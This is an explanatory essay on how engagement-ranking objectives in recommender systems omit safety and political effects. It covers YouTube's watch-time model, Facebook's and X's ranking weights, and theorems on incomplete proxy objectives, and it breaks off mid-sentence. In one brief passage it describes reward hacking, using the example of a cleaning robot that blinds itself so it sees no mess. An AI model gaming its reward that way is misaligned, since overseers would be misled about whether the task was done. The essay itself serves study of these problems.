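# Proxy objectives that omit safety and political effects: engagement ranking and its side effects

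## Engagement goals and what they leave out

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the posts, videos or products that each user of a service sees. Social media feeds, news aggregators, streaming services and online shops all depend on such systems. Most predict engagement, which is user behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies and shares. Companies record this behaviour because they take it as a sign of value. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) defines engagement as behaviour that arises in the normal use of a platform and that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or some other party. Engagement can correlate with value in general and still be a very poor sign of it in particular cases.

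Suppose a video service gives its recommender a single goal, to increase watch time. Real services come close to this. YouTube moved from counting views to counting watch time in 2012, and TikTok's two key metrics are retention and time spent, according to *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by a working group of recommender specialists. The software estimates how many minutes each user would spend on each available video and shows the videos with the highest estimates. A false video expected to hold a user for nine minutes therefore outranks a true one expected to hold them for eight. A clip that leads strangers to harass someone is still scored only on the minutes people spend watching it. The calculation also leaves out whether months of angry political commentary make viewers despise neighbours who disagree with them.

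Watch time is a proxy objective here, a measurable goal that stands in for everything the designers or users want. Safety, truth and the state of political life are omitted factors, which people care about but the proxy objective leaves out. When the pursuit of watch time changes an omitted factor, the change is a side effect.

Side effects can be good. Stray and colleagues report that more varied recommendations typically raise engagement, at least up to a point, so a service that optimizes for engagement may end up with a more diverse feed without aiming for one. We therefore can't tell whether a factor will increase or decrease just because the goal omits it. That depends on whether the factor helps the goal or competes with it, and for safety and political effects, we need evidence to know which.

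Platform safety means protecting a service's users and others from harms such as harassment, incitement, exploitation and dangerous falsehoods. Social media companies have mostly handled it through content moderation, a separate process that removes posts that break the rules. The recommender then ranks whatever remains. This separation helps explain how a ranking goal can omit safety without anyone at the company believing they have neglected it. But moderation rules only sort posts into allowed and forbidden, and allowed posts still differ a great deal in how much harm they do. Moderating posts one at a time also can't catch harms that come only from many posts together. Moehring and colleagues give the examples of compulsive use and lost sleep, which can occur even when every post is unobjectionable.

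A system that ranks only by watch time is a simplification. Many real systems add other signals to the score, such as the credibility of a source. Some come closer than others to ranking by watch time alone, and outsiders often can't tell how close.

### Three political outcomes

"Political effects" is a loose phrase, and it hides at least three outcomes that need not move together.

Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* (Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual measure, a "feeling thermometer" on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Researchers subtract a person's rating of the other party from their rating of their own, so someone who rates their own party 75 and the other 30 scores 45. In the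 American National Election Study, a long-running survey, the average gap grew from 22.64 degrees in 1978 to 40.87 in 2016, mainly because people came to dislike the other party more.

Party identification is the sense of being a Democrat or a Republican. People acquire it young and rarely change it, even when their circumstances change a lot. Opinions on issues such as immigration, a war or a criminal investigation are distinct from party identification. Iyengar and colleagues stress that hostility does not require extreme opinions, and that in some settings affective polarisation can grow while disagreement over policy shrinks.

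The hostility shows up in people's choices as well as in their survey answers. In one experiment, participants chose between two applicants for a college scholarship, and about four in five partisans picked the applicant from their own party. Even when the applicant from the other party had clearly better grades, the probability that a partisan chose that applicant never exceeded 30%.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) moved some American users of X from a chronological feed (posts from followed accounts, newest first) to the platform's algorithmic feed for about seven weeks. The users' policy priorities and views of current events shifted in a conservative direction, but their affective polarisation and party identification did not change significantly. Whether the feed appears to have a political effect therefore depends on which outcome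 one looks at. People keep a party identity for decades, so it's not very surprising that seven weeks of different posts didn't change it significantly, and that null result is weak evidence about the other outcomes.

Stray and colleagues use "radicalisation" only for the process in which a small number of individuals break with mainstream norms and may turn to violence, whereas polarisation is a hardening of divisions across a whole population. A feed could contribute to one without any visible sign of the other.

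### Omission, bad measurement and loopholes

People tend to run together three ways in which an engagement goal can fail.

The designers may leave something out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, imagine a feed whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure. Quality and diversity take effort and money, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure at all. So the designers put revenue and quality into the goal and leave out the other two. (The authors go on to prove that, under certain conditions, such an omission eventually costs more than the optimisation gains.)

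Designers may also include the right thing but measure it badly. Early news recommenders treated a click on a headline as proof that the reader valued the article, which led to clickbait. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a September 2020 workshop, attributes clickbait entirely to the difference between what users value and what they click. Other kinds of engagement have the same weakness. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) point out in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* that a user may reply to a post out of anger or watch addictive videos out of temptation.

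A loophole is different because someone finds an easy way to raise the metric. Moehring and colleagues describe creators who urge their followers to like a post because they think the ranking rewards likes, and retailers who offer sweepstake entries in return for reshares. A like solicited this way carries much less information about the post.

Bad measurement and loopholes overlap. Clickbait begins as bad measurement and also becomes a loophole once publishers write headlines to attract clicks. The distinction is still useful because the two problems need different fixes. To counter clickbait, companies including Yahoo and Facebook turned to dwell time, the time a reader spends on a page before returning to the list. Dwell time measured interest better than clicks did, but it wasn't neutral. If older people read more slowly, it overstates how satisfied they are. To counter solicited likes,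 a platform can give likes less weight.

Neither kind of repair fixes an omission. A perfectly accurate count of watch time that nobody could fake would still measure only watch time. Even a recommender that captured what each user values on reflection would leave out everyone who never opens the app. Improving the measure of one thing can also make an omitted one worse. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) warn in *What are you optimizing for?* that a move from clicks to time spent in the app may reduce clickbait but could increase addiction. They present this as a possibility, not a measured result, but the mechanism is simple. The new goal rewards long sessions whether or not the user is glad of them afterwards.

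### Why safety and politics are the usual omissions

The system logs each click immediately, along with the user, the post and the time. Safety and political effects differ from clicks in nearly every way that matters to an engineer choosing a goal.

Political effects are slow to appear. It is hard to design recommender systems around any outcome that takes months or years, and political attitudes are an extreme case because so much else influences them in the meantime. Polarisation in the United States began to increase decades before social media existed, and Stray, Halevy and colleagues note that several other developed countries with similar internet use show no increase. A platform therefore can't tell from a trend line whether its ranking made polarisation better or worse. It would need a long experiment to find out, and even that would miss effects that spread from the users in the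 experiment to everybody else.

Recommender systems can also harm people who don't use them, an effect economists call an externality. Driving directions can send traffic through a quiet neighbourhood whose residents never installed the navigation app. A much graver case is Myanmar, where the military used social media to spread hate speech and disinformation about the Rohingya minority amid a series of human rights abuses. Such posts can target people who have no account. Non-users produce no clicks, watch time or survey answers, so the data the recommender learns from doesn't record the harm to them.

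Even effects on users are hard to measure. Platforms have many orders of magnitude more behavioural data than survey answers or labels from paid raters. They do survey users and can ask about almost anything, but users stop answering if they get too many questions. Paid labels are expensive, and some labelling work may harm the raters' mental health.

Safety is also harder to define than watch time, because people constantly dispute what counts as hate speech but not what counts as a minute of video. Every definition of hate speech has drawbacks, since a stricter rule protects some people from attack but prevents others from speaking. A company that includes "safety" in its ranking goal has to choose one definition and defend it to people who wanted another.

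Even a well-intentioned company would face these obstacles. Moehring and colleagues add that companies also have a commercial motive for the omissions, because platforms reward product teams for short-term gains in usage, and investors reward companies that deliver large audiences to advertisers. A team that gives up watch time to improve safety takes a visible loss for a benefit that few people can see. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of a given omission comes from real difficulty and how much from convenience. The two reinforce each other, because companies have little reason to fund better measurement of something that no team's targets include.

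In practice companies have patched their systems one problem at a time, often after the problem had become widespread. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues add that this favours the problems most visible to the designers and their social circles. A harm in a distant country or an unfamiliar language (the example is not theirs) would get less attention. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), one of whom works at the short-video company Kuaishou, wrote in *The 2nd Workshop on Human-Centered Recommender Systems* that clicks and engagement no longer capture what matters to people. They named safety among the values that researchers still have to bring into recommendation.

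### The vase in the robot's way

In AI safety, the idea goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which named it "negative side effects". In the paper's example, a designer rewards a robot only for moving a box from one side of a room to the other. A vase of water stands in the way, and the robot will probably knock it over because going around it takes slightly longer.

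Penalizing the robot for breaking the vase would not stop it from shorting out an electrical socket or damaging a wall, and it may not be feasible to list every such disruption in advance. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argues that a goal about one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment". A system that pursues such a goal hard enough will accept a major disruption elsewhere in return for even a tiny advantage on its task. The designer meant something closer to "move the box, subject to common sense", but did not write down the common-sense constraints. Side effects are much more likely in more complex environments, which contain more things that the goal fails to mention. The paper credits an earlier, informal discussion of "low impact agents" with a version of the problem.

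"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" distinguishes negative side effects from reward hacking, in which a system exploits a loophole in its reward. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might cheat by switching off its own vision. A robot that breaks a vase while moving a box has still done its task properly, because the box is where the designer wanted it. An omission in a feed's objective can go unnoticed for a long time for the same reason, since watch time goes up as intended and every chart the team looks at shows success.

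*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a later thesis on side effects, makes the link to feeds explicit by listing recommenders that radicalise their users alongside robots that break equipment. The comparison illustrates well how a system can ignore effects that its objective omits, but it fits less well in two respects.

Amodei and colleagues thought that systems which only output recommendations to a human, such as speech systems, typically have limited potential to cause harm, because a person decides whether to act on the output. That reassurance seems much weaker for a feed. Each user is free to scroll past its recommendations, but it makes them to an enormous number of people at once, and no one reviews them before users see them.

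Another difficulty is deciding what counts as damage. Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be negative on average because the existing state of the world may reflect human preferences, and a disruption moves away from it. That is plausible for a room that somebody furnished, but much less obvious for political life, which nobody arranged to their liking and which many people want to disrupt. They partly concede this by treating side effects as a stand-in for harm to other people's interests, so that a side effect everyone likes need not be avoided. *Be Considerate* (2021) addresses the harder case, in which one party's benefit is another party's loss. People who share an office would agree that a robot shouldn't break a vase there, but they would disagree about whether a feed that moved its users' policy priorities to the right had done damage.

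## How a feed is ranked by predicted engagement

When someone opens a social media app, the service has to pick a short list of posts out of millions. Most large platforms do this in much the same way. X, formerly Twitter, has described its method in unusual detail in the notes to its code for the "For You" feed, which users see by default (X, 2026).

The system first collects candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows. To find others, it converts the user's past behaviour and every post into lists of numbers, then picks the posts whose numbers most closely match the user's. It then drops duplicates, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted. It also drops posts more than 48 hours old, according to Antipov's (2026) article on a Russian security news site, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is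 worth 40 times more than a like").

A neural network then estimates how likely the user is to take each of fifteen actions in response to each remaining post. These actions include liking, replying, reposting and following the author, as well as muting the author and reporting the post. The network bases its estimates on what the user has liked, replied to and shared before.

The next step turns the fifteen probabilities into one number:

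score = sum of (ranking weight × predicted probability), over all the behaviours

The ranking weights set how much each predicted behaviour counts. Behaviours that X wants have positive weights, and behaviours such as blocking and reporting have negative ones. The probabilities are specific to each viewer, so the same post has a different score for each person.

X then adjusts the scores by hand-set rules. In the code that Antipov describes, a post from an account the user doesn't follow keeps 0.75 of its score. Each further post by the same author counts half as much as the one before, down to a minimum of a quarter of its score. The system sorts the posts by score, keeps the top ones, runs a last filter and shows the result.

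### A worked example

Suppose a feed predicts only likes and comments, and has two posts to rank for one user. The probabilities here are invented.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment counts 30 | Score if a comment counts 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 20% | 0.5% | 0.35 | 0.225 |
| Post B | 5% | 2% | 0.65 | 0.15 |

A like always counts 1 point. If a comment counts 30, post A scores 0.35 (0.20 from likes and 0.15 from comments) and post B scores 0.65 (0.05 from likes and 0.60 from comments), so B ranks higher. If a comment counts 5, A ranks higher, with 0.225 to B's 0.15. The two posts tie when a comment counts 10.

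The predictions about the user are the same in both cases, and only the weight has changed. A network can learn from data how likely a comment is, but someone at the company has to decide how much a comment is worth, because the data can't determine that. Only the ratios between weights affect the order, since doubling every weight doubles every score.

### Where safety rules enter

Most of X's safety rules act outside the score. After the system has selected the top posts, a visibility filter removes those with labels such as spam, violence or gore. Antipov adds that some labelled posts are hidden only from strangers' recommendations and stay visible to the author's followers. The notes to *the algorithm*, X's older code, list legal compliance, product quality, user trust and revenue as the purposes of its visibility filters. Those filters could also coarsely lower a post's rank. But a post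 with no such label keeps its full score, however close it comes to breaking the rules. YouTube, by contrast, tries to recommend borderline videos less often.

The negative weights are to some extent a safety measure, but they are based on whether the viewer will object to a post. X's notes describe them as pushing down "content the user would likely dislike". A post that urges an author's fans to harass somebody may get very few reports from those fans, in which case its predicted chance of a report stays low and its score stays high.

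The target of the harassment can report the post, but Antipov explains that a report mainly changes what X recommends to people who behave like the person reporting. It also affects the ranking only if the post reached that person in their home feed. X has a good reason for this rule, because otherwise a group could pass a link around a chat and bury a post by reporting it together. The cost is that a victim who hears of the post from a friend has no influence on its ranking. (A report can still lead moderators to remove the post.)

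The network also scores each post separately from the other candidates. X did this so that a post's score wouldn't depend on which other posts were in the same batch. As with post-by-post moderation, the score doesn't count harms that build up over many posts, except where they change how the user is likely to behave. X later rearranges the list so that neighbouring posts are less alike, but more variety doesn't necessarily prevent those harms.

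Outsiders can see where X applies its safety rules in ranking, but not how it decides that a post breaks them. Kumari reported in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* (2026) that X withheld the systems that use Grok, its language model, to predict whether a post breaks the rules. The company said that publishing them would help people evade the rules.

### YouTube's move to watch time

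YouTube chose its ranking goal after an argument among managers. *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*, which retells the story from John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters*, traces the argument to an email of September 2011. Cristos Goodrow, who had joined YouTube that February to run search and discovery, wrote to its leaders that "all other things being equal, our goal is to increase [video] watch time". YouTube's main metric at the time was the number of views. Goodrow argued that people who watched longer were more satisfied, and that more watch time would bring in more advertising and more creators.

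In March 2012 YouTube launched a recommender that optimised for watch time. Later that year its leaders set a target of one billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, ten times the level at the time. YouTube reached the target in early October 2016.

The watch-time metric did not include Goodrow's condition, "all other things being equal". The same article blames the watch-time target for radicalising viewers, but it relies mostly on individual stories, which can't separate the effect of the ranking from other influences on a viewer.

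*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) describes YouTube's system at the time, in which one neural network picked candidate videos and another ranked them. The ranking network predicted expected watch time instead of the probability of a click. Expected watch time is the chance that a user clicks, multiplied by the minutes they would watch if they did.

The method is a small change to logistic regression, a standard technique for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Ordinary logistic regression learns the odds of a click, the number of times people clicked divided by the number of times they didn't. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* explains that YouTube's engineers weighted the training examples, giving each clicked video a weight equal to the time the user spent watching it and each ignored video a weight of 1. The odds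 then become total watch time divided by the number of ignored showings.

Suppose YouTube shows a video 1,000 times, and 50 people click and watch for an average of 6 minutes. With 300 minutes of viewing and 950 ignored showings, the model learns odds of 300/950, or about 0.316. The true average is 300/1,000, or 0.300 minutes per showing. The two are close because few people clicked. In general, the learned odds equal the true expected watch time divided by (1 − p), where p is the share of showings that lead to a click. The estimate is about 5% too high at a 5% click rate and double the true figure at 50%.

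If another video gets only 20 clicks in 1,000 showings, but each of those viewers watches for 20 minutes, its total watch time is 400 minutes and its odds are 400/980, or about 0.408. It therefore ranks above the first video despite getting fewer than half as many clicks, whereas a system that ranked by clicks would put the first video higher.

For a new video, the trained model outputs a number x, the logarithm of these odds. The system then computes e^x to estimate watch time. *Deep Neural Networks for Youtube Recommendations (Paper Summary)* (2017) calls the results probabilities, but they are odds and can be greater than 1.

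Covington and his co-authors found that predicting watch time did much better than predicting clicks. Their test gave more credit for ranking long-watched videos highly, so it showed that the model was good at predicting watch time but not that watch time was the right objective.

### Facebook's meaningful social interactions

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would favour posts that led to "meaningful social interactions" between people. Facebook was trying to replace one proxy objective with a better one, and Zuckerberg expected people to spend less time on the service as a result.

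Facebook's weights became public in September 2021, when Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of the Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a significant comment was worth 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on how the two people were connected, such as whether they were friends or strangers.

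That is where the 30 in the worked example comes from. A comment takes more effort than a like, so it is reasonable to treat it as a sign that the post mattered to someone. But an insult takes effort too, and the new score gave a comment the same points whether or not it was friendly. Publishers soon noticed this.

Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in the Washington Post in October 2021 that from 2017 Facebook had counted every emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to four likes in 2018, to one and a half in 2020, and to zero that September.

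With a weight of zero, an angry reaction no longer raised a post's score, but it didn't lower it either. A user angry enough to press the button might well also write a comment, which still earned the post points. To demote posts that provoked anger, Facebook would have needed a negative weight, which would also have penalised posts about real injustices.

### What X's published weights show

Twitter released its ranking code on 31 March 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (2023), by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, called this the first time a major social media platform had published its engagement formula. Twitter kept the formula's weights outside the code because it changed them often, and published them in a separate file.

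*What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a New York University research centre, reported that the first version of that file counted a reply as much as 27 reposts and a like as much as half a repost. A reply therefore counted 54 times as much as a like. Twitter soon halved the reply weight. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* reproduces the revised file, which gives a weight of 13.5 to a reply and 75 to a reply that the post's author then engages with. Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist who found the file, thought the heavy emphasis on replies made Twitter's score very similar to Facebook's.

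Elon Musk promised to keep the published code up to date, but X didn't do so, according to Social Media Today. The company released new code in January 2026 and again that May. In the May notes, X gives the formula but no values for the weights, and says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system. Features are the inputs to the predictions, so removing them didn't remove human judgement from the weights. X published the working values on 13 August 2026, and they were still set by hand.

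The table compares the revised 2023 file with two later sets of values. The 2023 figures for negative feedback and reports come from *Twitter Ranking Factors & Process 2023* (2023), a blog post that copies the file. The August 2026 values come from Antipov. The last column comes from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, so it deserves less trust than the others.

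| Predicted behaviour | Revised 2023 file | August 2026 | About December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 | not given |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | 20 between users who follow each other; otherwise not given |
| Sharing by copying the link | not given | 20 | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74 (negative feedback in general) | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Report | −369 | −234 | −234 |

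Reports of the August release differ on one value. Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* lists 8 for following the author, but Antipov and Mick both list 4, so 4 is more likely.

The falling reply weight would change the outcome for the two posts in the worked example. A reply was worth 54 likes in the first 2023 file and 27 in the revised one, so post B, the one that draws comments, would win under both. In August 2026 a reply was worth 10 likes, and the two posts would tie. X once treated replies as the main sign of a good post, but it now gives the largest positive weight among the common actions to copying a post's link, perhaps because people do that when they want to show the post to a particular person.

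*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply the predicted probability that one viewer will act, not the number of likes or reports a post has already received. When the weights came out, many users divided the 234 points subtracted for a report by the 0.5 added for a like and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a comment to the code to clarify this. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to have any noticeable effect on the score. If it is a thousand times less likely, predicted reports subtract an average of 0.234 for every 0.5 that predicted likes add, so they offset less than half of what likes contribute to a typical post's score.

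The behaviours have changed as well as the weights. Narayanan was pleased that the 2023 formula left out dwelling, or pausing on a post while scrolling, because he thought rewarding it would promote trashy posts that people can't help staring at. By May 2026, dwelling was among the fifteen predictions.

X has also tried to stop posts from gaining rank by fishing for replies. It now labels these posts, and according to its description of the label, predicted replies don't count towards their rank. Mick couldn't confirm that this is active, because the last switch isn't in the public code.

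None of these weights refers to politics, but they could still favour some political posts over others if those posts draw more of the behaviour that scores well. A comment in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argues that populist and right-wing accounts get a disproportionate share of reactions through emotional and insulting posts, so a model trained on reactions will favour them without anyone instructing it to. This is an expert's opinion rather than a measurement, but the mechanism fits the formula.

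404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* describes a study in which replies made up only 6.8% of interactions but had an outsized influence on what X showed people next. Democrats in particular replied to posts that clashed with their values, and the feed then showed them more such posts. The weight given to replies may be only part of the reason, because each reply also enters the user's history, from which the network predicts that the user will reply to similar posts again. Someone who wants fewer of these posts would do better to press "not interested" than to argue in the replies.

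## Why maximising an incomplete goal harms what it omits

Maximising an incomplete goal harms an omitted factor only if something connects that factor to the ones in the goal. A robot moving a box won't break a vase in another room, because the vase isn't in its way. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the connection is a limited resource that all the factors share.

In the model, the state of the world is described by L numbers, one for each factor that people value. Total value, U, increases whenever one factor increases and the rest stay the same. Each factor has a minimum value. A function C represents the limit on the resource. C also increases with every factor, and a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0. Increasing any factor therefore uses more of the resource, and once none is left, one factor can increase only if another decreases.

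The designers give the system a proxy objective that includes only J of the L factors, where J is smaller than L. The proxy may weigh those J factors wrongly, but it must rise whenever one of them does. The system then changes the world step by step. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume only that it stays within the resource limit and, in the long run, raises the proxy as high as that limit allows, so their results don't depend on which algorithm it uses.

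By Theorem 1, if the system eventually settles in one state, every omitted factor is at its floor in that state. Suppose the proxy omits diversity, and diversity is still slightly above its floor. The system could lower diversity a little and use the resource this frees to raise a factor in the proxy. The proxy would go up, so the system had not yet settled. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsurprising and add that the final state needn't be bad, because the floor might be tolerable or the gains elsewhere might outweigh the loss.

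### A feed with four factors

In their example, a feed's designers include ad revenue and engagement quality in the proxy but leave out content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of these four quantities. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and screen space.

Suppose that every floor is zero and that the feed starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with little revenue or quality but plenty of diversity and well-being. The paper describes a similar hypothetical starting point for a feed in chronological or random order. The squares already add up to 100, so there is no slack. Suppose the system then raises revenue and quality equally and lowers the other two equally.

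| Revenue, quality, diversity, well-being | Proxy (first two) | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Total value rises from 16 to 20, the most the limit allows, then falls back to 16 and ends at 14.1, below its starting value. The last step is the most wasteful because it adds 0.14 to the proxy but reduces total value by 1.86.

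The early gains make the later loss hard to foresee. A team that tested the new ranking at (5, 5, 5, 5) would find revenue and quality five times as high as before. Even a team that managed to measure all four factors would find the total up by 4 and would be right to approve the change. The proxy keeps rising after the total passes its peak, so a team that sees only the proxy would mistake the move from 5 to 7 for further success.

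A different pair of factors wouldn't have helped. The paper plots every possible pair, and each one eventually leaves people worse off than at the start. In this version, every pair ends at 14.1. A proxy with three of the four factors would end at 17.3, below the best possible 20 but above the starting value of 16. With a floor in place, adding one more factor to the goal can therefore turn a net loss into a net gain.

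Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the turn from gain to loss by what they call sensitivity, which measures how much total value changes when a little more of the limited resource goes to one factor:

sensitivity of factor i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

A factor's sensitivity is the value that a little more of it adds, divided by the amount of resource that increase uses. It can be read as how much people care about the factor in the current state. For this feed, it equals 1 ÷ (2 × the factor's current level). At the start, revenue has a sensitivity of 1/2 and well-being only 1/14, so resource does seven times as much good when moved from well-being to revenue. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are 1/10, and no transfer can improve the outcome. By (7, 7, 1, 1), well-being is seven times as sensitive as revenue. The system still moves resource from well-being to revenue because the proxy omits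 well-being.

### Losses without a floor

The loss in the feed example stops at 14.1, and removing the floors wouldn't change that. A diversity of −3 uses as much of a squared budget as a diversity of 3, so pushing diversity below zero frees none of the budget. The paper describes the example as meeting the conditions of its second theorem, but the example can't show the unlimited loss that the theorem is about.

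An example with two factors can. Engagement w and safety p share a budget of 4, so w + p can be at most 4, and

value = 2 − e^(−w) − e^(−p)

An extra unit of any factor matters less the more of that factor there already is. Zero is only a reference point on the scale, so a negative value for safety means conditions are worse than at that point.

| Engagement | Safety | Value | Sensitivity of engagement | Sensitivity of safety |
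|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.58 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.73 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| 6 | −2 | −5.39 | 0.002 | 7.39 |

Value rises by only 0.15 at first. By the time engagement reaches 6 and safety falls to −2, value is more than 7 points below its peak, and with engagement at 10 and safety at −6 it would be about −401. More engagement can add almost nothing by then, while each further loss of safety lowers value by more than the one before.

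Theorem 2 gives the general condition under which this happens, called compactness. If the problem meets this condition, a system that keeps pushing any incomplete proxy towards its maximum will end up at or below any given level of total value, however low, provided the floor of an omitted factor is low enough for that level. If compactness fails, there is at least one incomplete proxy that a system could maximise while total value keeps returning to an acceptable level.

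Compactness here means that, for any level of value, the possible states worth at least that much all fit inside a box that has finite size and includes its own edges. So a big enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. In the two-factor example, every possible state worth 0 or more has both engagement and safety between −0.69 and 4.69, so value must be negative once the system gets engagement above 4.69.

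In the proof, compactness guarantees that some state has the highest proxy score among all possible states worth at least the chosen level. If an omitted factor's floor is low enough, the system can reduce that factor slightly from that state and raise the proxy further. The highest proxy scores therefore lie outside this set of acceptable states, and a system that approaches them has to leave it.

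Compactness would fail if value in the example were simply w + p. Then (1, 3) and (6, −2) would both be worth 4, and the system could trade safety for engagement forever without making anyone worse off. For that to be true, people would have to accept more watch time as full compensation for any loss of safety, however severe.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions that together guarantee compactness. Each factor's sensitivity must never rise as the factor grows, and must shrink towards zero. Value and resource use must each be a sum of terms, one per factor. An extra unit of any factor must use at least some minimum amount of the resource. The two-factor example meets all of these conditions, but the squared budget in the feed example breaks the last one when a factor is near zero.

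### Teachers, contractors and genies

Economists had already found a similar problem in how employers pay people. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the tests and stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't measure.

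One of the paper's formal results concerns a building contractor whose customer can measure whether the work finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. The contractor can divide effort freely between speed and the unmeasured qualities, and the job is worthless if the unmeasured qualities get none. Any bonus for finishing on time then leads the contractor to put all the effort into speed. Among contracts that pay a fixed sum plus a share tied to measured results, the best is therefore a fixed wage with no bonus, even for a contractor who doesn't mind financial risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom also cite research on electronics companies, which tended to employ their own sales staff instead of independent representatives where individual performance was hard to measure. Their theory predicts this pattern, though other causes could produce it too.

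Their solution works poorly for software because it relies on people doing a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, and a recommender without a goal has no comparable default behaviour. The nearest equivalent is probably to stop optimising and show posts in chronological order.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that if people care about one of those variables, the outcome may be very bad. He compared this to the old stories of genies and King Midas, in which people get exactly what they ask for. *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, a page on the website of a 2025 book about the dangers of advanced AI, uses Russell's remark to argue that the best solution to a problem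 tends to lie at an extreme.

Russell wrote that this often happens. Under Theorem 1, it always happens in a narrower case, where all the factors draw on one resource and the system settles. If a variable shares nothing with the goal, maximising the goal does not push that variable in either direction.

### Does safety compete with engagement?

For feeds, the most doubtful assumption is that safety always uses up some of the resource that engagement needs. Screen space is limited, so a borderline post in the top position displaces a milder one. But safety competes with engagement for that space only when the less safe post holds people's attention better, and how often that happens has to be measured.

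Within the model, the two can also rise together for a while. If the four-factor feed starts at (1, 1, 5, 5) instead, the squares add up to 52, so nearly half the budget is unused. Revenue and quality can both rise to 5 without reducing diversity or well-being, and total value goes from 12 to 20. The trade-off begins only when the budget is used up. A real service that removes spam might likewise improve both safety and watch time. Past increases in both safety and engagement are therefore weak evidence that the two will keep rising together under stronger optimisation.

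A lasting link between safety and engagement would be a more serious problem for the theory. If harassment drives users away, some safety increases watch time, so maximising watch time preserves some safety and Theorem 1 fails. Suppose the highest engagement the feed can reach at safety p is 4 − (p − 1)². This is greatest when p is 1, so the system would keep safety at 1 however low the floor was. With the same value formula as before, the result is worth 1.61, whereas an engagement of 3 with a safety of 2 would be worth 1.81. Users would get less safety than they would choose, but their loss would be limited.

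Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that the case for rewarding test scores is stronger if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-level thinking, and weaker if the two compete for the teacher's time. Stray and colleagues found that varied recommendations raise engagement up to a point, which suggests that diversity in a feed supports engagement at low levels and perhaps competes with it at high ones.

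For safety, a helpful link protects only the people whose departure would cost the service some watch time, which excludes anyone without an account.

Political effects fit the model less well than safety does. The model has a single value function, which suits one person or a group that agrees, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave combining several people's preferences to future work. Most people would presumably count lower affective polarisation as a gain, but they would disagree about whether the rightward shift that Gauthier and colleagues measured on X was harmful. The theorems can't classify a change as harm when people disagree about it.

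### When harm has a floor

Theorem 2 also requires an omitted factor that can get extremely bad. In the two-factor example, if safety had a floor of 0, the system would stop at (4, 0), where value is 0.98. With a floor of 1, it would stop at (3, 1), where value is 1.58, the same as at the start. With any higher floor, maximising engagement would leave people better off than at the start.

Content moderation is an attempt to build such a floor, but only for harms that moderators can identify in a single post. A floor may also be terrible in itself, as the worst case of violence against a minority would be.

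A newer result, from Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), doesn't require unlimited losses, because true value stays between −1 and 1. They study goals that score only outcomes and are fixed in advance by the designer. They define catastrophe using two baselines. The first is a policy chosen in complete ignorance, such as an untrained neural network controlling a humanoid robot, which falls over and lies there harmlessly. The second is a very capable system that maximises an arbitrary goal and may rearrange the world into something nobody wants. They assume that the second does much worse than the first, and they call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold between the two.

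The theorem sets a minimum on how much information about people's true preferences the goal must contain if a fully capable system is to stay above the threshold:

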